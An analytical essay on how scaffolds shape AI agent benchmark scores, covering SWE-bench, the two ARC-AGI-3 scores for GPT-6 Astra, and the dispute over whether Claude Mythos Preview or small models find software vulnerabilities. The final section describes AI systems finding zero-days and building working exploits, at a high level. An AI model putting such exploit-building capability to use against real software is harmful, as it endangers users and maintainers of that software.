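Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They tested this by running each combination of three models and three scaffolds twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| % solved | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
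| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal scaffold had no retries and no checks on the model's work. The improved scaffold retried failed tool calls and selected relevant text for the model's input. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. On average, the variance in a given model's score across scaffolds was 18.5, and the variance in scores across models on a given scaffold was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8.

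Their numbers are correct, but the ratio largely reflects what they put into the grid. They picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that ran from deliberately bare to fully equipped. Splitting the variance in this grid and in Zheng and colleagues' grid of three models and seven scaffolds gives opposite answers:

| Share of variance | Model | Scaffold | Particular pairing |
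|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 77% | 18% | 5% |

Zheng and colleagues compared models that were much further apart, and their result is close to the 81%, 14% and 5% that Bulut found in the better-connected part of the SWE-bench leaderboard. Whether models or scaffolds matter more therefore has no general answer.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also point out that models changed order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. In their other example, a search tool changed the order of two models on SWE-bench Pro. But the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model, so by itself it could only reorder models that were nearly tied.

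Hardy and colleagues studied rankings with a more general method in October 2026. They analyzed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each marked as a success or failure. Their statistical model of each benchmark treats the log-odds of success as a sum:

log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + pairings of these.

The researchers estimated each term's variance from the data. They used these variances to calculate how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results from code, but only 0.15 for a test of using websites.

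Adding unlimited tasks to any one benchmark would have raised the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability more, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated that, on individual tasks, changing the scaffold probably matters more than changing the model. Two scaffolds can have similar overall scores and still solve different tasks. This difference would matter for a capability threshold that concerns one dangerous task rather than an average score.

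The SWE-bench estimates are less certain than one would expect from the number of runs. The data covered 24 models but only 26 pairs of model and scaffold, so only two models appeared in both scaffolds. Many of the other estimates have wide intervals for a similar reason.

### Progress over time

Trends in scores raise a similar problem, because developers usually run new models in new scaffolds and hardly anyone runs a new model in an old one. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when models and scaffolds improve together, a series of scores can't show how much each contributed.

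On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 35.2% in the scaffold Terminus 2, and GPT-5.3-Codex later scored 78.4% in another scaffold, SageAgent, a rise of 43.2 points. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in Terminus 2, so one could credit 29.5 points to the new model and 13.7 to the new scaffold. Counting the scaffold change first could give a different split, but calculating it would require a run of GPT-5 in SageAgent.

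Meng and colleagues asked whether models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, had improved especially on hard tasks. In METR's data, success on longer tasks has risen faster in recent years. They showed that a simple model in which a single ability rises steadily reproduces most of this pattern, because once a system solves nearly all the easy tasks, further improvement can only show up on the hard ones.

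To look for any remaining effect, they used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer without a scaffold or tools. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 did better than predicted by about 0.40 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%.

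This gain can't come from a better scaffold, so it is good evidence that the models themselves improved, including through longer reasoning. It doesn't show how much of the progress on SWE-bench or in METR's time horizons came from scaffolds, because solving a short programming problem is different from working through a large project. METR found that commercial products did no better than its own scaffolds, which makes it less likely that scaffolds account for most of the rise in time horizons, but it tested only a few models. Running older models in current scaffolds would be a more direct test, as long as companies keep those models available.

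### Disclosing the scaffold with the score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card". It would describe the computer and limits on the run, the tools, the text the model sees, the rules for retrying and stopping, the records kept, the checks on the model's work, and its permissions. The card would not require everyone to use the same scaffold, but the researchers want testers who claim that one model is better than another either to run all the models in one scaffold or to run at least two models in two scaffolds each.

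Using a standard scaffold would make scores easier to compare, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as one of their two options. It may not be enough, though, because it could suit some models better than others and would hide gains that users can get from other scaffolds. An objection to separating a model from its scaffold is that nobody uses a model without one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that the separation is artificial when someone is choosing a complete agent, but not when someone reads the score as a ranking of models.

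They also argue that better models won't solve the problem, because recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold, since the model receives only what the scaffold passes to it. This overstates the scaffold's role, because the model still has to interpret an error message and try something else. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often corrected failed tool calls themselves, and Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold of about 100 lines.

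A card would take little work to fill in, but companies compete on their scaffolds and may not want to reveal them. Several groups want the card to contain more. Vats and Golev want leaderboards to report tokens, turns in which the agent does nothing useful, and types of failure. Anthropic wants benchmarks to specify both the memory each task is guaranteed and the higher limit at which the system stops the task. Dates and versions matter too, because scaffolds change. Epoch AI, for example, made major changes to its SWE-bench scaffold in February 2026.

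Running more combinations is the larger expense, because testing two models in two scaffolds takes twice as many runs as testing them in one. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected running it there to cost about $20,000.

Disclosure also doesn't prevent a company from trying twenty scaffolds and publishing a complete card for the best one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop this kind of selection. A card would be more useful if it also showed how many scaffolds the company tried and whether the company tuned them on the same tasks that produced the score.

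## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two official scores

Scaffolds for coding agents differ mostly in the tools and checks they add, but a scaffold can also change a model's score just by controlling how much of its earlier thinking the model sees. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small, unfamiliar games. It scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, and neither scaffold had a code interpreter or search engine.

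The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. Its benchmarks are meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmarks therefore use problems that are new to the test-taker and that people can solve without special knowledge.

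### A refinement loop on ARC-AGI-2

Each task in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, shows a few pairs of colored grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of these tasks at $0.81 each. Poetiq, an outside team, built a scaffold around the same model, and ARC Prize (2025) verified its score as 54% at $31 per task, which is 23 points higher at 38 times the cost.

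Poetiq's scaffold is a *refinement loop*. In the loops that ARC Prize describes, the model proposes rules, software tests them on the task's solved examples, and the model revises them until one fits every example. This suits ARC-AGI-2 because a rule that fails on a solved example must be wrong, so the software can give useful feedback without knowing the answer. The method would help less on questions without solved examples.

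ARC Prize put such systems in a separate category on its leaderboard and described the existing ones as domain-specific. It expected AI companies to build the more general ideas into their own systems. On ARC-AGI-2, models without an outside scaffold overtook Poetiq's system within months. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 with 135 games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to reproduce a small picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. A new player has to find out by experiment that one key turns the bucket, another dips it, and the picture in the corner is the target.

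The games wait for the player, so speed doesn't matter, but the number of actions does. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score for a completed level is

(h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline. An AI that takes 20 actions against a baseline of 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A level can earn slightly more than 100%, but a whole game can't. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what earlier levels taught.

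To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by how many actions they took and used the upper median. It kept only games that at least two people completed, which is why it says humans can solve 100% of them. But the average tester scored only about 48% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

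Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at any length, or call a tool, without lowering its score. A scaffold that lets the model try out moves in a simulation before making them can therefore raise the score directly.

ARC Prize divided the games into 25 public ones, 55 *semi-private* ones for testing companies' models, and 55 private ones for its competition. Scores on the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in *ARC-AGI-3*, but as harder in its current testing policy. The public games were easier for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

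### Why ARC Prize began with a minimal scaffold

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same few lines of instructions and no tools. The instructions told the model that it was playing a game and should win, and added, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

ARC Prize did so little mainly because a scaffold can contain its designers' understanding of the games. To demonstrate this, it released a scaffold that solves all the public games by replaying a human's moves. Designers can also help less obviously, by choosing tools that suit grid games or by advising the model how to explore. ARC Prize wanted to test models as it had tested people, with no briefing and no tools.

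Researchers built general scaffolds while working with only three games, and ARC Prize then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. On a variant of a game called tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the minimal scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with both. ARC Prize concluded that gains from specially engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games.

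The example doesn't quite support this conclusion, because tr87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The Duke scaffold succeeded on one new game and failed on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists the Duke team's agent at 50.2% on the 25 public games. The three familiar games could account for at most 12 of those points, so most of the score came from other games. The experiment is better evidence for ARC Prize's other conclusion, that models could read the grids and use the controls well enough to win.

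In the minimal scaffold, however, the four models that ARC Prize tested around the launch scored only 0.1% to 0.5% on the semi-private games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize examined 160 of their replays and reasoning records. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never turned this into a plan. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 discovered turning and dipping by its sixth step but never combined them to copy the picture. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, or completed a level by luck and took a wrong theory into the next.

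### An early custom scaffold

Opus 4.6 did far better in a custom scaffold on launch day. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08% on the public games for $1,005. In this scaffold, one copy of the model directs other copies to explore and act in the game but doesn't play itself. The other copies report back in short summaries, so old grids never fill up the directing copy's input.

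Symbolica compared its result with the same model's score without the scaffold, which was 0.25% at a cost of $8,900. That score appears to come from the semi-private games, so the difference doesn't properly measure uplift.

People argued online about whether Symbolica had built the scaffold for the test. Its developers said it wasn't specific to ARC-AGI-3, while critics thought its prompts plainly were. The scores for individual games show no sign that Symbolica had fitted the scaffold to particular games. It averaged 34% on the three games that outside teams had seen before the launch and 36% on the other 22. The prompts could still contain advice that helps only with games of this type, which ARC Prize also counts as overfitting.

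ARC Prize lists such results on its community leaderboard and normally doesn't verify them. By the end of July 2026, three scaffolds there had reached 99% or more on the public games, at costs of $400 to $2,986. OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, had scored 5.2% in May, although ARC Prize had adapted it to the games and given it memory and code execution. The entries may use different models, which could also contribute to the gap.

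### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember

Official scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's researchers read the records of play and found that the scaffold was discarding two kinds of information.

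The scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning, which companies usually hide from the user, after every action. In the bucket game, the model might privately plan to turn the bucket twice and then dip it, but reply only with the key for turning. Before its next action, it would see that key press and any brief note in its reply, but not the plan. It would then have to work out the game again from the record of moves.

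The scaffold also used *rolling truncation*, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 grids. Games can run to hundreds of grids, and by then the conversation no longer included the experiments that had shown what the keys do.

OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. With *retained reasoning*, the scaffold sends an identifier for the model's previous response, and OpenAI's servers add the model's private reasoning back into the conversation. With *compaction*, a summary replaces the older part of a conversation that has grown too long. The model loses detail but can keep conclusions, such as which key turns the bucket.

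These settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. According to OpenAI, the model needed less thought for each move because it could build on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Lost reasoning may also explain some of what ARC Prize had seen in the spring. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that an object had a mirror image, which was the key to the game, but then went through theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. A model that has to reinterpret a game every turn could easily behave like this. But the behaviour came from a special run in which the model was asked to describe its thinking more explicitly, so it could probably look back on more of its thinking than in a normal run.

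A scaffold that gave Sol a method for playing the games raised its public score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it had seen, and use it to plan moves. Sol scored 95.4%, which is probably a little too high because the team took games that scored below 80%, reran them at a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Still, Sol's scores on the same 25 games ranged from 13% to 95%.

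The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI, ruled out scaffolds that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all users of its API (the interface through which outside software uses its model) can turn on. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

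Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't establish that Sol beats Opus 5, despite The Decoder's headline.

### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two conditions that the organization began reporting in September. The *Standard harness* is a minimal scaffold, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

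ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that influences how much the model thinks before it replies. All these scores are for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
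| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 points at low effort, where Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter harness.

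Effort hardly mattered when Astra kept its reasoning, probably because the model could build up its understanding of a game over many turns. In the Standard harness, it had to recover that understanding from its notes on every turn, which was probably harder at low effort, when it did little thinking.

In the bottom row, Astra oddly scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the Provider Adapter harness had no reasoning to retain, so the 61.5-point gap between the harnesses in that row must come from something else, such as compaction. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

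Keeping the reasoning also saved money. At the same effort setting, the Standard runs cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter harness used 49% fewer tokens. Still, all twelve runs exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

With the Provider Adapter harness at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they eventually solved a game.

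### How much of the score came from the scaffold

Astra's 99.9% required both the better model and the better memory, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the scaffold. The scaffold's two memory settings, retained reasoning and compaction, contain no knowledge of the games, and they had brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public set. In ARC Prize's minimal scaffold, the semi-private score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra.

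The choice of scaffold also affects how fast progress seems to be. ARC Prize's results page lists Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 70 points in less than six weeks. The page doesn't label the scaffold, but the GPT-6 figure is clearly the Provider Adapter score. The rise from Opus 5 to Astra's best Standard score is 32.5 points, less than half as much.

The same page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, all from November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter to reach 100%.

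Comparing July with September in the minimal scaffold also assumes that the scaffold didn't change, but it may have. According to OpenAI, the July scaffold kept brief notes with the record of moves but dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. In September, ARC Prize described notes that the model can keep "throughout the environment", meaning for the whole game. Both descriptions could fit the same software, since a model can always repeat its notes in each reply. But if the scaffold now protects notes from truncation, it has improved the model's memory.

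ARC Prize mentions no such change in its report on Astra, its testing policy or *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the documentation for its testing software. In any case, better notes are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. In OpenAI's test, Sol kept all its reasoning and still reached only 38.3%, though on the public games.

The July scores raise a similar doubt. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's models through an older kind of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from better memory.

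### Astra with a code sandbox

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a more elaborate scaffold called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs in an isolated environment. Astra built a different set of tools for each game, including programs to read the grid, simulate the rules and search for a good sequence of moves. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat, one for guards on patrol, and one to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

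ARC Prize cautions that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a PRO-LONG result reflects the model and its tools together. The tools matter a great deal because the test counts only moves made in the game. Astra can search thousands of simulated moves, none of which count, before making a real one, while a person has to hold the maze in their head.

A person who presses a key still remembers why they pressed it, so in this respect the Provider Adapter harness treats Astra more like a human tester than the Standard harness does. But both harnesses let the model reread an exact record of what it wrote, which the human testers couldn't do.

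### What a fair test would measure

One of ARC Prize's arguments for the Standard harness is that it makes models easier to compare. Each company manages its models' memory differently, so if every model ran with its own company's software, a difference in score could come from that software. ARC Prize also can't inspect that software, and it doesn't see the reasoning that OpenAI's servers preserve between Astra's turns.

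ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, which provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Astra used its notes well. It invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". A person with a poor memory and a notebook can still be intelligent, and keeping good notes is arguably part of what the test should measure.

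OpenAI argues for retaining the model's private reasoning because its models are trained that way. During training, the conversation history includes this reasoning, and a summary replaces the history when it gets too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex work the same way. Training therefore does little to teach the model to copy its plans into its replies. A scaffold that deletes the reasoning puts the model in a situation it never trained for, so the score partly measures how well it copes with the loss. The instructions at launch made this worse because they told the model that its reply would carry over but not that its private reasoning would be deleted.

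This argument is strong if the aim is to find out what Astra can do for its users, who normally have these features. It is weaker as an argument about general intelligence, because ARC Prize wants to test how well a system adapts to an unfamiliar situation. The argument from training could also excuse a company that trained a model to depend on a scaffold full of advice about grid games and then complained that any other scaffold handicapped it. Such a system might do very well without being general. Tufa Labs, for example, won ARC Prize's 2026 competition with 72.56%, which is more than Astra scored in the Standard harness, although on different games. According to Faisal, all the winning systems can run offline.

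Chollet's rule easily separates retained reasoning, which is useful in any long conversation, from a prompt about grid games, which is useful only on this test. The rule will be harder to apply to a feature that began as a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 and that a company later offers to everyone. ARC Prize predicts in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best general scaffolds will move into companies' products. It cites the precedent of chain of thought, which researchers first added by prompting and OpenAI later built into its reasoning model o1. If a company did the same with Zeng and colleagues' method of writing a game's rules as a program, next year's Provider Adapter score could include help that this year's rule excludes.

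ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is better than choosing one. The gap between them is also useful because it indicates how much a model depends on its developer's memory software, and Astra at low effort depends on it almost completely.

### Why neither score is the bare model's

Astra's 62.7% score, like its 99.9% score, measures the model together with a scaffold. The Standard harness, used for the 62.7% score, resends text from earlier turns, asks again when a reply has the wrong format, and stops a run that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect of this last rule negligible, because a level finished so late would earn at most 4%. But the rule could also prevent a model that learns slowly and then plays well from earning points on later levels.

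A test made of single questions has a fairly clear minimal scaffold, but a game of several hundred turns doesn't. If the scaffold sent only the current grid, the model would have no record of its earlier moves and could hardly learn what a key does. Any fuller scaffold requires deciding which parts of the history to keep. Keeping visible replies but not private reasoning is one such decision, and it isn't obviously more neutral than keeping both.

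The Provider Adapter score is further from a bare score because it depends on summaries and stored reasoning that OpenAI's software manages. ARC Prize turns tools off by default, but it can check only its own side of the connection. It acknowledges that a company could give a model tools behind its API without testers knowing.

If a capability threshold were set at 50% on this test, Astra would cross it in the Standard harness at high effort or above but not at medium. In the Provider Adapter harness, it would cross at every setting. Anyone who can use Astra through OpenAI's API can turn on retained reasoning and compaction, so a threshold about what people could do with the model should use the Provider Adapter score.

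## Finding software vulnerabilities: Claude Mythos Preview and small models

ARC Prize tried to keep human knowledge of its games out of its official scaffolds, but companies that look for security flaws in software build as much of their experts' knowledge into the scaffold as they can. When such a system finds a flaw, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed, and this became a subject of public dispute in April 2026.

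A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working attack that uses one. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about. AI systems had found zero-days before Claude Mythos Preview. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an agent built on a Gemini model, found one in the database program SQLite after researchers pointed it to recent changes in the code.

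On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried more about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks than about its ability to find flaws.

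### AISLE's test on isolated code

Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that the system around the model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports a test of eight small or cheap models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased: a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

AISLE cut out the function (a self-contained block of code) that contained each flaw and put it in a prompt. It added context about what the code did and often a hint about what to consider. Each model answered in a single call, without tools.

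All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw, and Qwen3 32B labeled the OpenBSD code robust.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. AISLE reran six of the models three times each on the flawed and fixed versions. The table shows these results next to the grades for the OpenBSD flaw and for an older test on a short program that looks flawed but is harmless.

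| Model | OpenBSD flaw (AISLE's grade) | Called corrected FreeBSD code safe | Called harmless program safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | Not run | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

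Fort calls this pattern "jagged" because the models' ranking changes from one task to the next. Each column covers a single piece of code, though, so the table is weak evidence about which model is better at security work in general.

The false alarms are a bigger problem for AISLE's argument. The six models that AISLE reran found the real flaw in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in the corrected code in 12 of 18 runs. In a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model with this record would report the real flaw along with about 666 false alarms.

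The false-positive rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the corrected function looks almost the same as the flawed one and the prompts encouraged the models to look for flaws. But even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false reports for each real one. Fort replies that this is why the surrounding system has to check what the model reports. That is reasonable, but AISLE's experiment didn't include such a system.

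### What AISLE claims and what it sells

Fort acknowledges most of these limits. He describes the scores as an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they searched a whole codebase without hints. He also says that AISLE didn't test tools or repeated attempts, and that Mythos is almost certainly very capable. He argues only that Anthropic exaggerated how exclusive Mythos's abilities are, and that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to the right function anyway.

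AISLE has a commercial reason to make this argument. It runs a system that finds and repairs flaws using models from several companies, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos.

AISLE's record of real discoveries is better evidence than its test. Fort reports more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 software projects, including all 12 that the encryption library OpenSSL announced in one release. In a later comment, Fort says that AISLE leads Anthropic in four of the eight categories that researchers at UC Berkeley track, including the total number of zero-days. These counts show that a system without Mythos can find serious flaws, but they depend on how long and how widely each company has searched. They also don't show that small models were enough, because AISLE used a range of models.

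*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) is an outside account by the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reports that AISLE's system and two other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities. Mythos then found one more vulnerability. The earlier tools had already led to fixes for the flaws that were easiest to find, so the smaller number doesn't mean Mythos is worse at finding them.

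### Semgrep's test on whole files

Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, published a counter-test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked five other models to find the vulnerability, giving them either the whole file or just the function that contained it. Each model had eight runs per condition. The table counts the runs in which the model's main finding was at least partly right.

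| Runs out of 8 | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given the whole file and in at least 60 of 80 when given only the function. The second figure is a minimum because Semgrep's tables give different counts for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen. Choosing the function for the models raised their success rate by more than 70 percentage points, far more than most of the coding scaffolds did.

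*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Semgrep ran the models through Claude Code with access to various tools, although Semgrep's own article doesn't mention this. If the post is right, an ordinary coding scaffold did not make up for the lack of information about where to look.

Semgrep concludes that none of the models could find these flaws without "extremely revealing hints", and it says AISLE's prompts explained how the flaw worked. But its own results support part of AISLE's case. When the models were given only the FreeBSD function, with no description of the flaw, most runs identified it at least roughly. Still, none of the 40 FreeBSD runs produced a complete answer, and only three of the 40 OpenBSD runs did.

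In another 18 whole-file runs, all counted as failures, the model mentioned the right function but named a different problem as its main finding. Opus 4.6 did this in seven of its eight FreeBSD runs. A scaffold that checked every suspected problem might have found the right function in as many as 21 of the 80 runs.

Semgrep didn't run Mythos in either condition, so its test can't show how much better Mythos would have done. The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw during about a thousand runs of its own scaffold, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Those runs covered much more than the file containing the flaw, so it is unclear whether Mythos had more or fewer attempts at that file than the eight Semgrep gave each model.

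Semgrep also has an interest in the outcome. It found that models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious places in the code. Semgrep sells something close to this, and it calls the result "not unwelcome".

### Searching, detecting, checking and exploiting

Splitting the work into steps resolves much of the disagreement. Fort separates scanning a large codebase, recognizing a flaw, checking the report, building an exploit and writing a repair. The following table shows who or what did each step except the repair.

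| Step | AISLE's test | Semgrep's whole-file test | Anthropic's work with Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | AISLE picked the function | Semgrep picked the file and the model searched it | The scaffold ranked files and Mythos searched them |
| Detecting | The model | The model | Mythos |
| Checking | AISLE already knew the answer | Semgrep already knew the answer | Mythos ran tests, and the scaffold detected crashes and validated reports |
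| Exploiting | The model discussed it but ran nothing | Not tested | Mythos built working exploits |

The chance of getting from an unsearched program to a working exploit is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = P(search) × P(detect) × P(check) × P(exploit),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. When researchers pick out the flawed function themselves, they set P(search) to 1. AISLE's eight successes out of eight are an estimate of P(detect) for one flaw, and Semgrep's whole-file results show how low the product of the first two terms can be.

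Anthropic's scaffold also contains expertise, in its rules for ranking which files to examine first. But those rules work on any program, including one whose flaws nobody has found. AISLE picked its function because Anthropic had already announced that the flaw was there. A good scaffold might have picked the same function, as Fort says, but it would also have picked many harmless ones, and the model would have had to distinguish the flawed function from those.

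Zhang and colleagues' rule about the division of labour applies here. AISLE's test supports the claim that small models can recognize a particular flaw when shown the right code, but not that they can find unknown flaws, because AISLE made the decisions that such a search depends on. A scaffold that contains enough human expertise can supply the capability the tester wants to measure, in the extreme case by identifying the flaw so that the model only has to confirm it.

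A better test of AISLE's view would run the same scaffold over an entire codebase, first with a small model and then with Mythos, and count the real flaws and false alarms from each. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticizes Anthropic for not saying how often Mythos flagged sound code. Without that figure, the small models' false-alarm rates cannot be compared with Mythos's.

### Building exploits

The clearest evidence for a difference between models concerns the last step, turning flaws into usable attacks. According to the same article, Mythos produced 181 such attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes the biggest advance as building exploits rather than detecting flaws.

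The difference is smaller on the CyberGym benchmark, where Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Opus 4.6 already solved two thirds of the tasks, which limited how much higher Mythos could score, whereas a count of attacks has no fixed maximum. But the Firefox count comes from one program and may reflect a few techniques that Mythos could use repeatedly.

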